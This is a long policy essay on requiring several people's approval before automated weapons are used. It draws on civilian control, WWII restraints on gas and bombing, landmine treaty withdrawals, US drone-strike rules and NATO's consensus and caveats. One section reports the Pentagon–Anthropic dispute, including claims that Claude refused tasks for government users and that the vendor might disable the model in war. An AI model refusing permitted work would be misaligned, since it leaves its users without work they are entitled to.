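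Desch measured civilian control by whether civilians get their way when they disagree with officers. By this standard, control is excellent when a president overrules every general, so the measure does not capture the risk that the president will misuse force. Desch's finding is also compatible with Gibler's, because a foreign threat may make the army more obedient to the leader while removing the institutions that could stop the leader from misusing it. Lasswell was probably wrong about who would end up in charge, but control of force could still become concentrated.

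### Brakes that depended on needing people

Friedberg's brakes worked partly because the state needed things from people who could refuse. Automation affects each of these needs differently.

The clearest check that would be lost is the need for soldiers. A government that wants a mass army has to persuade legislators to draft their voters' children, and opposition to the draft during the Vietnam War helped to end it. A government that buys drones doesn't have to make that case. Lasswell partly anticipated this in 1941, when he expected unskilled workers to lose value in war, as they had in factories, and to receive "less consideration" as a result. He still thought rulers would have to look after morale, because disaffected workers could easily sabotage an assembly line. Automated factories would give rulers less reason to worry about such sabotage.

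A government still needs taxpayers to fund a war against a major power, which would cost trillions of dollars, but it depends on them much less to fund a force for use at home. As a rough illustration, 100,000 armed drones at $1,000 each would cost $100 million, less than one ten-thousandth of the House's $1.15 trillion defence bill. Software, maintenance and spare parts might multiply that several times, but the government wouldn't need to raise taxes.

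The government may come to depend more on private firms, since only a few companies make the most capable AI models. A company can refuse to sell, or sell only under certain conditions, but this restrains the government only weakly if it can switch to another supplier.

Distrust of the state and the division of authority are the checks on concentrated control of force that depend least on manpower. Congress can still withhold money or refuse to authorize a new command, however few soldiers it needs. But legislators will have to object on principle, without pressure from angry families, and Gibler's work suggests that such objections are weakest when the country feels threatened.

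### The Anthropic designation

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested whether relying on private firms restrains the government. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in domestic surveillance. On February 27, 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

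Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The Pentagon had made its written case in a four-page memorandum, warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the government did not contradict its evidence. The company therefore had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its contract.

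The memorandum also claimed that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, later explained that the company had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to go beyond one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role. The speed objection does apply to calling a supplier for approval, but Congress or a court could settle the same limits in advance.

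On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, whereas the law before Lin refers to an "adversary". The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

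The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound. Lin had examined one of them, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. But no one can fully predict what an AI model will do, and at the hearing in May Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded, according to Lin's ruling, that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models, so its unpredictability is a reason to test them all.

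The majority's reading of the law may matter more than the facts of the case. The majority asked what Anthropic does and treated the company's motives as irrelevant, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court. Judge Karen Henderson objected in dissent that any contractor able and willing to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable would now count as a security risk for that reason alone.

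The best argument for the Pentagon, which doesn't depend on sabotage, is that a military can't plan around a critical supplier that "reserves control" over lawful uses of its product (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). Many people who want a distributed veto would agree that an unelected private company is a poor choice to hold one. But as Lin pointed out, the Pentagon could have bought from someone else without labelling the company a danger.

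The dispute began months before the war, but the war influenced the courts. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Courts could defer in the same way to an order suspending the requirement that several people approve the use of force, even if those people were judges or legislators.

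On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Whatever the judges decide, the Pentagon has other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks.

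### Real, exaggerated and invented threats

Tilly compared some governments to protection rackets, because they charge people for protection against dangers that are imaginary or that the governments themselves created. A threat is real if an enemy has the means and the intention to do roughly what a leader says it will do. It is exaggerated if the danger exists but is smaller or further off than the leader claims, and invented if there is no danger or the leader has staged it.

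Russia's build-up around Ukraine in early 2022 was real, and outsiders could check it because commercial satellites photographed the troops. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was exaggerated. American politicians and Air Force officers warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had helped show that it had only a handful. President Eisenhower had doubted the gap all along, so the pressure to exaggerate doesn't always come from the leader. In 1939 Germany invented a threat by faking a Polish attack on one of its own radio stations the night before it invaded Poland.

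Leaders can invent threats more easily where they control the news. Weeks (2014), in *External Threats and Domestic Public Opinion*, argues that leaders of non-democracies have more room to inflate threats and so persuade citizens to value order over freedom. Democracies can also be misled. In August 1964 Congress authorized force in Vietnam after reports of two attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, the second of which almost certainly never happened. Legislators voted within three days, relying on the administration's summary of intercepted messages. To check the claim of a second attack, they would have needed the messages themselves, which later raised serious doubts about it.

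To tell the three kinds of threat apart, outsiders need evidence that doesn't pass through the leader's office, such as raw radar tracks, an ally's intelligence or testimony from officers the leader can't dismiss. They also need forecasts specific enough to be proven wrong, such as a claim that an enemy will have 500 missiles by next year rather than a claim that the danger is growing.

Outsiders can also check whether the government acts as if it believes its own warning, as Judge Lin did in the Anthropic case. Days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would treat it as essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed using the company's newest model in sensitive work. Lin concluded that nobody in the government really feared sabotage. The appeals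 court majority considered a different danger, that Claude might refuse a task, which is real but can arise without an enemy. The same label covered both dangers, so outsiders have to ask which one the evidence supports.

Even a real threat doesn't justify every measure a leader takes in its name. The government should therefore have to show how keeping the particular approval requirement it wants to suspend would make the country less safe.

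There may be very little time to examine a leader's claim of a foreign threat. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and cited the threat from North Korean communist forces. Prosecutors later accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang weeks earlier to provoke a clash he could use as a pretext, which he denied. Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but about two and a half hours after the declaration its members voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later said the members could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly, whereas machines that fully obeyed those orders might have closed the building before the members arrived.

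## How restraints on force have fared in past wars

No state has fought a major war with automated forces that needed several people's approval to attack, so the evidence on whether such a rule would last has to come from other restraints. Governments have tried to limit which weapons they use, whom they attack and who must approve a strike. Some of these limits lasted through years of total war, and others collapsed within weeks.

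### Three limits in the Second World War

Between the world wars, governments condemned three ways of fighting as inhumane: sinking merchant ships with submarines, bombing civilians and using poison gas. Britain and Germany both wanted to respect all three limits when they went to war in September 1939. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, the American political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994) compared how the three limits fared.

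The limit on submarine attacks was the first to fail. The major powers had agreed, most recently in 1936, that a submarine could not sink a merchant or passenger ship without providing for the safety of the people on board. Hitler hoped to avoid a conflict with Britain and America, and U-boats sailed with strict orders to obey the agreement. On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, a U-boat captain torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. He claimed to have mistaken it for an armed cruiser, although the evening was clear and the U-boat had come within 800 yards. Britain said the attack was deliberate and took defensive measures that broke at least the spirit of the agreement. German submariners cited those measures when they asked to attack freely, and by October they were largely attacking without restriction.

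The limit on bombing lasted longer. No treaty covered it, but Britain and Germany agreed at the start of the war not to bomb undefended civilians and cities, and kept to this for about nine months. Germany bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam during that time, and historians dispute whether those counted as defended cities. In May 1940 British aircraft attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany, perhaps by mistake at first, and Germany did not retaliate. Then, on the night of August 24, twelve German bombers overshot their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. Churchill had good reason to suspect a mistake, but called for retaliation the next day and sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. The reprisals that followed ended the restraint.

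The restraint on gas, by contrast, held between Britain and Germany in the Second World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its first use, and the two countries promised each other to comply. Several incidents could have ended the restraint. Polish troops used mustard gas against German soldiers at a bridge in 1939, and German commanders chose to assume that Poland's leaders had not ordered it. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs in the Italian harbour of Bari. The gas spread through the water and over the town, and the Allies tried to cover it up. At Anzio a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons, and gas drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him. Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its death camps, but it did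 not use gas on the battlefield even as it collapsed.

### Military culture

Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. U-boat crews had trained to attack merchant shipping and take every opportunity to do so. The Royal Navy thought battleships decided wars and had little interest in using submarines against merchant ships. In December 1939 a British submarine, the *Salmon*, surfaced to stop the German liner *Bremen* instead of torpedoing it, and the liner escaped when a German aircraft appeared. The British air force had built itself around bombing an enemy's homeland, whereas the German air force mainly planned to support the army. Neither country's army liked gas. German commanders wanted fast offensives, which gas would have slowed, and British officers had resented working with civilian chemists in the previous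 war.

In Legro's account, an armed service that wanted to use a weapon treated an enemy's mistake as a provocation, while a service that disliked the weapon explained the mistake away. Legro tests four theories on seven episodes. The cultural theory fits all seven, and the theory that armed forces always push for escalation fits only three. These results are weaker evidence than the counts suggest, because Legro chose the episodes and judged the cultures already knowing how each episode had ended.

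Culture also seems better at explaining who broke a limit first than whether the limit survived. Britain was attacking German merchant ships without restriction by the spring of 1940. The US Navy, like Britain's, had neglected submarines, according to Legro, yet it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan's dependence on shipping probably mattered more to that decision than any naval tradition.

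### Retaliation, usefulness and taboo

Fear of retaliation is a rival explanation for the restraint in using gas. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it repeatedly in China, against enemies who could not respond in kind. Japan hardly ever used it against American or British troops, who could have retaliated with gas of their own.

A simple model shows when this fear should work. Suppose a state gains g by using a banned weapon first, after which both sides use it and each loses c a month. If the war has a probability p of continuing from one month to the next, the expected later loss is pc/(1 − p), so the state should keep the limit if

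g < pc/(1 − p).

The expected loss is nine times c if p is 0.9 and equal to c if p is 0.5. If the victim can't retaliate, c is zero and any gain is enough. Fear of retaliation is also weak when the attacker expects to win almost immediately, which is how a surprise attack by a huge swarm is supposed to work.

Japan's use of gas in China also tested whether other countries would enforce the limit. By 1942 Britain had reports that left little doubt that Japan had used gas. The British Army preferred to ignore them, because retaliation might have led Japan to use gas in India. That was sensible at the time, but Britain's military chiefs still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. Legro takes this as a sign that they simply did not want a gas war.

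Gas may also have stayed unused because it wasn't useful enough. It contaminated ground that attackers wanted to cross, and its casualties needed a lot of care. But Legro notes that every major participant thought gas had significant military value, especially in a surprise attack. Britain planned to spray mustard gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded in 1940, so an invasion might have ended the limit on its use.

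In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked the military chiefs to consider using gas against Germany. They advised against it, partly because they preferred ordinary bombs. Churchill was not convinced but gave up, complaining that he had to oppose both "the parsons and the warriors". Although no rule required the chiefs' consent, this is one of the better examples of several people stopping an angry leader from using a banned weapon. The war lasted long enough for them to spend three weeks on their answer.

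The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that fear of retaliation can't by itself explain why states have refrained from using chemical and nuclear weapons, and that moral norms were a significant part of the reason. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam, which had none to retaliate with. Legro mentions that American troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered gas illegitimate for the same task. That distinction is hard to explain by military usefulness alone.

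The taboo against gas has limits, however. Iraq had joined the Geneva Protocol and still used gas extensively against Iran in the 1980s, when Iran had little ability to respond in kind. Taboo and deterrence probably strengthened each other in Europe, but one war isn't enough evidence to tell how much each contributed.

### What statistics add

The political scientist James Morrow studied a much larger set of wars. His data cover all interstate wars from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991, according to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*. He divided each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan, and rated how well each side obeyed the laws of war in nine areas, including the treatment of prisoners.

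*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) rates each side's compliance with the laws of war on four levels, from full to none. Each side tended to behave worse when the other did. This reciprocity was 28% to 162% stronger when both had ratified the relevant treaty than when one or neither had. The prospect of stronger retaliation also made full compliance somewhat more likely. Democracies that had ratified a treaty behaved better than democracies that had not, partly because democracies did much of the century's bombing, which no treaty ever covered. For other governments, ratification made little difference unless the enemy had ratified too.

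States obeyed the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and the rules on civilians worst, with a gap of about one level on the four-level scale. Morrow explains the gap by who can break each rule. Soldiers can't use gas until their commanders supply it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a civilian. The enemy then can't easily tell whether the government has abandoned the rule or lost control of a few soldiers.

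The worst violations were generally government policy. When a government broke a rule as policy, its compliance fell to one of the two lowest levels in nearly three-fifths of cases. When individual soldiers were responsible, compliance stayed at the second-highest level about two-thirds of the time. Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, also finds that violations tend to come early in a war. A government that intends to drop an approval rule may likewise do so in the first days, when it expects to gain the most, rather than after years of strain.

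*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) examined all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and found that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed no fewer enemy civilians than states that had not. This was also true of democracies, and of wars in which both sides had signed. States killed significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, campaigns against guerrillas, long wars and wars for expansive aims. The paper concludes that states kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war production. Downes's *Restraint or Propellant?* likewise found no sign that democracies are more restrained. They were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 civilians in a war.

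These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Morrow also found that the rules on civilians worked worst. His more encouraging results come from averaging over prisoners, ships, gas and other matters. Neither study can fully separate the effect of a treaty from the intentions of the states that chose to join it. But both give reason to doubt that signing a treaty restrains a government that sees a large military gain in violating the treaty and no one able to punish it.

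### Landmines on Russia's borders

In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Russia never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left, with Poland's withdrawal taking effect last, on February 20, 2026 (Global Rift, *The Ottawa Treaty at 29*, 2026). All five cited the threat from Russia (Onalert, *Νάρκες κατά προσωπικού*, 2026).

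A landmine is roughly the crudest kind of autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever sets it off without further human action. Armies value landmines because they slow an invader cheaply, without soldiers having to stand nearby. Lithuania's defence ministry gave this purpose in May 2025 when it announced anti-tank mines along its borders with Russia and Belarus (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Lithuania to lay antitank mines along its borders with Belarus, Russia*). The Ottawa Treaty never banned anti-tank mines, but the same reasoning applies to mines that target people. Finland finished destroying its stock of about a million anti-personnel mines in 2015. It now plans to build a million new ones, according to *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026).

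Lithuania went further in March 2025, becoming the first country to leave the treaty banning cluster munitions, which are shells and bombs that scatter many smaller bombs. Its government argued that Russia was using these weapons in Ukraine and that Lithuania could not safely give up an effective weapon against a larger army. Lithuania owned none at the time and left the treaty to gain the option of acquiring them later.

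Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns of civilian casualties and damage to decades of humanitarian progress. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to monitoring figures that Global Rift cites.

These withdrawals are good evidence that threatened states drop restraints that weaken their defence. No leader had to mislead or bully anyone into leaving, and Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18. Distributing a veto among several people would not have kept these states in the treaty, because nearly everyone who might have held one agreed with leaving. But the threat was not the only factor, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty.

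The Ottawa treaty also has an exit rule that designers of an approval rule might consider copying. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the country is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Russia's neighbours left while they were at peace, but Ukraine was already at war and says it has "suspended" the treaty instead. Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say that the treaty doesn't allow this. Such a rule makes governments decide whether to leave before an emergency, when they can debate properly, but it can't stop a government from breaking it when that government is fighting for survival and no court will punish it.

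### Who signs off a drone strike

These limits all concern weapons or targets. American rules on drone strikes outside war zones are a closer parallel to multi-party authorization because they specify who must approve a strike.

In May 2013 President Obama signed guidance for strikes on suspected terrorists in places such as Yemen and Somalia. It required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. Lawyers and senior officials from several agencies reviewed each person nominated as a target. If the heads of the agencies agreed, the agency carrying out the strike could approve it. If they disagreed, or if the target was an American, the president decided. A dissenting official could therefore send the case to the president but could not block it, whereas the allied governments that reviewed NATO's targets in 1999 could block them.

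President Trump replaced Obama's guidance in 2017. The White House approved a plan for each country, and commanders chose targets within it without a high-level review of each one. This was a kind of standing authorization, with looser limits than Obama's because a target no longer had to pose an imminent threat to Americans. President Biden required White House approval again when he took office in January 2021, and in 2022 he issued permanent rules under which the president approved the people on the target list. In early 2025 the second Trump administration gave the decisions back to commanders. The United States carried out about ten strikes in Somalia in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, though the fighting there had also changed.

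Every major loosening or tightening of US drone-strike rules since 2013 followed a change of party in the White House. Foreign competition explains very little of these changes, since no rival state was running a faster drone campaign and al-Qaeda was not automating. The 2012 election also influenced the original rules. The New York Times reported that November that officials had hurried to write them in case Mitt Romney won and inherited a programme without clear limits. Public criticism of civilian deaths and secrecy also pushed Obama towards stricter rules.

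Military pressure mostly produced exceptions to the rules. Obama's guidance did not apply in "areas of active hostilities", which the president designated. Obama added the Libyan city of Sirte in 2016 for an offensive against Islamic State, and Trump added parts of Yemen and Somalia in 2017. Commanders could also act without the usual approval to defend American or allied forces. In July 2021, while Biden's stricter rules were in place, the US military used this exception to strike militants who were fighting Somali troops that had no American soldiers with them.

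Commanders complained that the reviews took too long, and some targets probably escaped as a result. But nobody has made a serious case that the reviews put the United States in danger of losing a war.

### What an approval rule would have to do without

Armies in Europe refrained from using gas in the Second World War partly because each side could retaliate. A rule that several people must approve a strike lacks that support, because a rival usually can't see how many people approved and so can't base its own restraint on the number. Talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty that would make this possible. If a government dropped its rule, people at home would have to impose the penalty, through courts, elections or a refusal to cooperate.

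How much the rule weakens a country's defence matters at least as much. If a state required three approvals for every interception, its parliament would probably vote to drop the requirement, as Finland's voted to leave the treaty banning landmines. Requiring three approvals before armed drones enter the capital would barely weaken the defence against a foreign enemy, so a government would find it much harder to blame the rule for a defeat.

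An approval rule can be as clear as the ban on gas. Any use of gas broke that ban, while Britain and Germany could argue endlessly over whether a city was defended. Similarly, an order either has the three valid signatures it needs or it doesn't. But the exceptions to the rule may be vague, and American presidents found it easy to exempt a new place by calling it an area of active hostilities.

Automated weapons can also stay locked until someone issues the codes, much as soldiers could not use gas until their commanders supplied it. This worked for gas because leaders mostly wanted to keep the limit. An approval rule has to work even when the leader doesn't want to keep the limit, so people whom the leader can't dismiss must control some of the codes. Under the drone rules, by contrast, every reviewer worked for the president, and a new president could replace the rules without asking Congress.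 A statute would be harder to remove, though a frightened legislature can also act quickly, as Finland's vote showed.

If Legro is right, the beliefs of the officers who work under the rule will matter too. Sooner or later, people will die because an approval came late. Officers who think the rule protects the country will then look for a faster way to reach the approvers, but officials under orders to treat slowness as the greater danger, as the Pentagon's AI strategy directs, will more likely cite the deaths as proof that the rule must be abolished.

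## How NATO combines unanimity with fast response

Any of NATO's 32 members can block an alliance decision, but NATO forces have to be ready to respond to a missile or drone within minutes. The alliance manages this by keeping the veto for slower decisions and letting commanders act quickly under rules that governments approved beforehand. NATO is probably the closest thing to a working distributed veto over military force, because no ally can dismiss another ally's government.

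### Consensus and silence

The North Atlantic Council, on which every member has a seat, makes the alliance's main political decisions without ever voting. According to NATO, members consult until they reach a decision they can all accept. Sweden's defence research agency, FOI (2024), points out that the founding treaty of 1949 doesn't mention this consensus rule, which developed through practice.

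Consensus is easier to reach than unanimity. As the Congressional Research Service (2003) explains, unanimity would require every member to vote in favour, while consensus only requires that nobody objects. The Atlantic Council describes a "silence procedure", under which a draft decision takes effect if no one objects before a deadline.

Counting silence as consent largely solves the problem of approvers who can't be reached, because an ambassador who doesn't answer doesn't delay the decision. If NATO instead needed an answer from all 32 ambassadors, and each had a 90% chance of answering in time, all of them would do so only about 3% of the time.

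A member that objects can still cause a long delay. In early 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, France, Germany and Belgium blocked planning for the defence of Turkey because they thought it would imply that war was inevitable. The block lasted about a month, until NATO moved the decision to a committee on which France didn't sit. Some US senators then proposed abolishing the consensus rule, but NATO kept it.

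Article 5 of the treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but the council must first agree that it applies. Each ally then takes "such action as it deems necessary", which could mean sending an army or medical supplies. The council has invoked Article 5 once, the day after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Members don't need Article 5 to defend themselves or to help each other. They can also call for consultations under Article 4, which commits nobody to act.

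### Officers who can refuse

Even after the council agrees on an operation, each member keeps control of its own forces. NATO's top military commander, the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), leads forces lent by members, who can set limits, known as caveats, on how those forces are used. *What are NATO's national caveats and why do they hinder rapid response?* (Tidey, 2025) gives examples. In Afghanistan, some allies restricted where their troops could go and which weapons they could use. Some countries require their senior officer in a NATO mission to get permission from home before joining any new operation. One country may let its pilots shoot at an object on radar evidence alone, while another requires them to see it first.

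In air campaigns, allies often post officers called "red card holders" at the operations centre, who can withdraw their own country's aircraft from a mission. This veto is narrower than one in the North Atlantic Council, because another ally can still fly the mission.

Mike Jackson, the British general who commanded the NATO force on the ground, used this kind of veto in June 1999, just after the Kosovo war. Russian troops had reached Pristina airport before NATO, and SACEUR, the American general Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runway to keep out Russian reinforcements. Jackson refused, reportedly telling Clark that he wouldn't start a third world war for him. Clark outranked Jackson within NATO, but the British government had the last word on British troops, and it backed Jackson.

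### Choosing targets in the Kosovo war

The air war against Yugoslavia that preceded this dispute is the best test of how much giving many members a veto hampers a campaign. NATO began bombing on March 24, 1999, to stop Yugoslav forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanians. Of its 19 members at the time, 13 sent aircraft. Greece, Iceland, Luxembourg and the three newest members did not, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work* (1999).

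GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how NATO chose what to bomb. Before the war, NATO approved about 50 targets, mostly air defences, and expected to hit them within two days. When Yugoslavia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, didn't give in, planners had to find more targets and get them approved one at a time. A target might go above the commanding general to the US president and defense secretary, the North Atlantic Council and some individual governments. Any member government could reject any target, though not every government examined every one.

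These reviews often added two weeks. Of 778 fixed targets that the general approved, 495 needed approval from a higher level, and more than 150 were still waiting when the war ended after 78 days. Governments also cancelled some approved targets while aircraft were on their way to them. Later in the war the general gained authority to approve mobile targets and fixed targets where planners expected fewer than 20 civilian casualties. This partial standing authorization covered the targets most likely to move before anyone could review them.

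A two-week review doesn't have to slow a whole campaign by much. If planners submit ten targets a day and each takes two weeks, the first ten come back after two weeks and another ten follow every day. In 1999 planners started with only a couple of days' worth of approved targets, and later approvals came irregularly. One official told GAO that planners had submitted several targets at an oil refinery but received approval for only some, so the bombing didn't shut the refinery down. Reviewing related targets as a package would have avoided this without taking away anyone's veto.

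### Whether the vetoes harmed the campaign

Many American officers were scathing about the bombing campaign. Admiral Leighton Smith, a former commander of NATO forces in the Balkans, called it "possibly the worst way we employed our military forces in history", according to the Hoover Institution. Some senior officials told GAO that the war lasted two or three times longer than it would have under normal American doctrine, which implies that four to six weeks might have been enough. They thought gradual bombing had given Yugoslav forces time to adjust and might have led Milosevic to underestimate the alliance.

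That estimate is an opinion about a hypothetical campaign. GAO interviewed more than 50 people involved in the actual campaign, but they were American officers, who had reason to prefer the American plan. They also blamed many things besides target reviews. NATO had ruled out ground troops, set vague goals and at first kept aircraft above 15,000 feet, and the American task force used a headquarters staff with little combat experience. Removing the reviews alone would presumably have saved less time than the officers estimated.

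The vetoes may also have made the war possible. Some senior officials doubted that the campaign would have begun if some allies had expected it to last almost three months. The allies wanted different things. One had historic ties to the Serbs, and in another, part of the governing coalition threatened to leave if NATO used ground troops. Even the US House of Representatives split 213 to 213 on whether to authorize the air war. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Major General Ronald Keys said no single target could win the war but many could lose it. If NATO had bombed central Belgrade in the first week and Italy had responded by closing its air bases, the campaign might have ended early in failure.

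GAO concludes that the alliance stayed united "perhaps because of" its departures from doctrine during the air campaign against Yugoslavia. The head of the US Air War College, in his foreword to a study by Lamb, an American officer, ranked NATO's cohesion among the campaign's most notable achievements, ahead of the Yugoslav withdrawal. NATO achieved its aims and lost nobody in combat. But Yugoslavia could barely hit back, so the allies could safely wait. They might not have survived a two-week review if the enemy had been bombing their airfields.

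The reviews didn't catch every mistake. On May 7 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency and got its location wrong. American reviewers didn't notice, because the databases they used still had the embassy at its old address.

### Defences that don't wait for the council

NATO defends its own airspace under a very different procedure from the one it used for Kosovo. Fighters around Europe stand ready to take off within about 15 minutes, and NATO operations centres can send them to inspect an unidentified aircraft without asking the council. Allies take turns providing this service, called air policing, for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which have no fighters of their own. Taking off to inspect an aircraft is much less serious than shooting at it, so governments can delegate the first decision widely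 while keeping tighter control of the second. For example, a national government decides whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner.

For missile defence, NATO governments agreed in advance on the rules for interception and on which commanders could apply them. A missile from western Iran takes about eight to ten minutes to reach southern Turkey, which isn't long enough to assemble 32 ambassadors. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that, according to Turkey's defence ministry, NATO defences intercepted Iranian ballistic missiles over Turkey on four days in March 2026, during the Iran war. A fragment from the first interception fell on a Turkish district but hurt nobody. Iran denied aiming at Turkey.

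NATO's 32 governments could agree to shoot down a missile headed for an ally's territory more easily than they could agree on almost any other use of force. The missile has no crew, hardly anyone would defend its right to be there, and shooting it down doesn't commit the alliance to strike back. Drones are usually similar, but they fly lower, often over towns, and it can be hard to tell whether one is attacking or off course.

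### Drones over Poland

On the night of September 9, 2025, between 19 and 23 drones entered Poland, most of them from Belarus. The incursion lasted from about 11:30 p.m. until 6:45 a.m., according to *2025 Russian drone incursion into Poland*. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down three or four drones. Schultz (2025) reports in *Flight test* that this was the first time NATO aircraft had engaged potential threats in allied airspace.

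*Dutch F-35 shoots down Russian drone over Poland*, by Jennings, reports that the Dutch jets were in Poland on NATO's air policing mission. Poland could use its own aircraft to defend its airspace. It isn't publicly clear who took each decision to fire, but the council didn't. Its ambassadors met later that morning, after Poland had asked for consultations under Article 4. A NATO source told Reuters that the alliance was not treating the incursion as an attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO jets shoot down Russian drones in Poland* (2025). Pilots from two countries had therefore fired on Russian drones before the allies had agreed how to interpret the incursion.

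Critics pointed out that Ukraine shoots down a much larger share of drones. General Alexus Grynkewich, the current SACEUR, still called the operation highly successful (Pavliuk and Romanenko, 2025, *NATO insists F-35 interception of Russian drone attack on Poland was effective*). Tidey reports that NATO officials didn't blame caveats for the result. NATO had sent some of the world's most expensive fighters after cheap drones, many of them apparently decoys. A shortage of suitable interceptors probably explains the result better than a lack of permission does.

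Shooting at the drones had risks too. Liang (2025), in *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*, writes that drone debris damaged a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola, but a Polish minister later said that a missile from a Polish jet had probably caused the damage.

Two days after the incursion, NATO launched Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen defences along its eastern border. The following week, three Russian MiG-31 fighters spent about 12 minutes in Estonian airspace, and NATO jets escorted them out without firing. Allied leaders were much more cautious about firing on crewed aircraft than on drones. In 2015, Turkey had shot down a Russian jet on its own authority, saying the jet had flown just over two kilometres into Turkish airspace, and a crisis with Russia followed.

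Twenty drones over seven hours is a very small attack. Russia launched 232 drones at Ukraine on the night in May 2026 when a Russian drone hit a block of flats in Galați, Romania, and injured two people. NATO has never used its arrangements against a saturation attack on that scale. The Galați drone was over Romania for only about four minutes, which was too short for a call to a distant capital. But even a pilot with full authority to fire might have hesitated, because the wreckage could have fallen on the city.

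### More power for the commander

Grynkewich has been trying to loosen national control since the Polish incursion. In October 2025 he called for a single air and missile defence system, which would remove caveats, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. Most defence ministers who met in Brussels that month wanted fewer caveats in northern or eastern Europe. Sweden's minister recommended his country's practice of letting the pilot or ship's commander decide.

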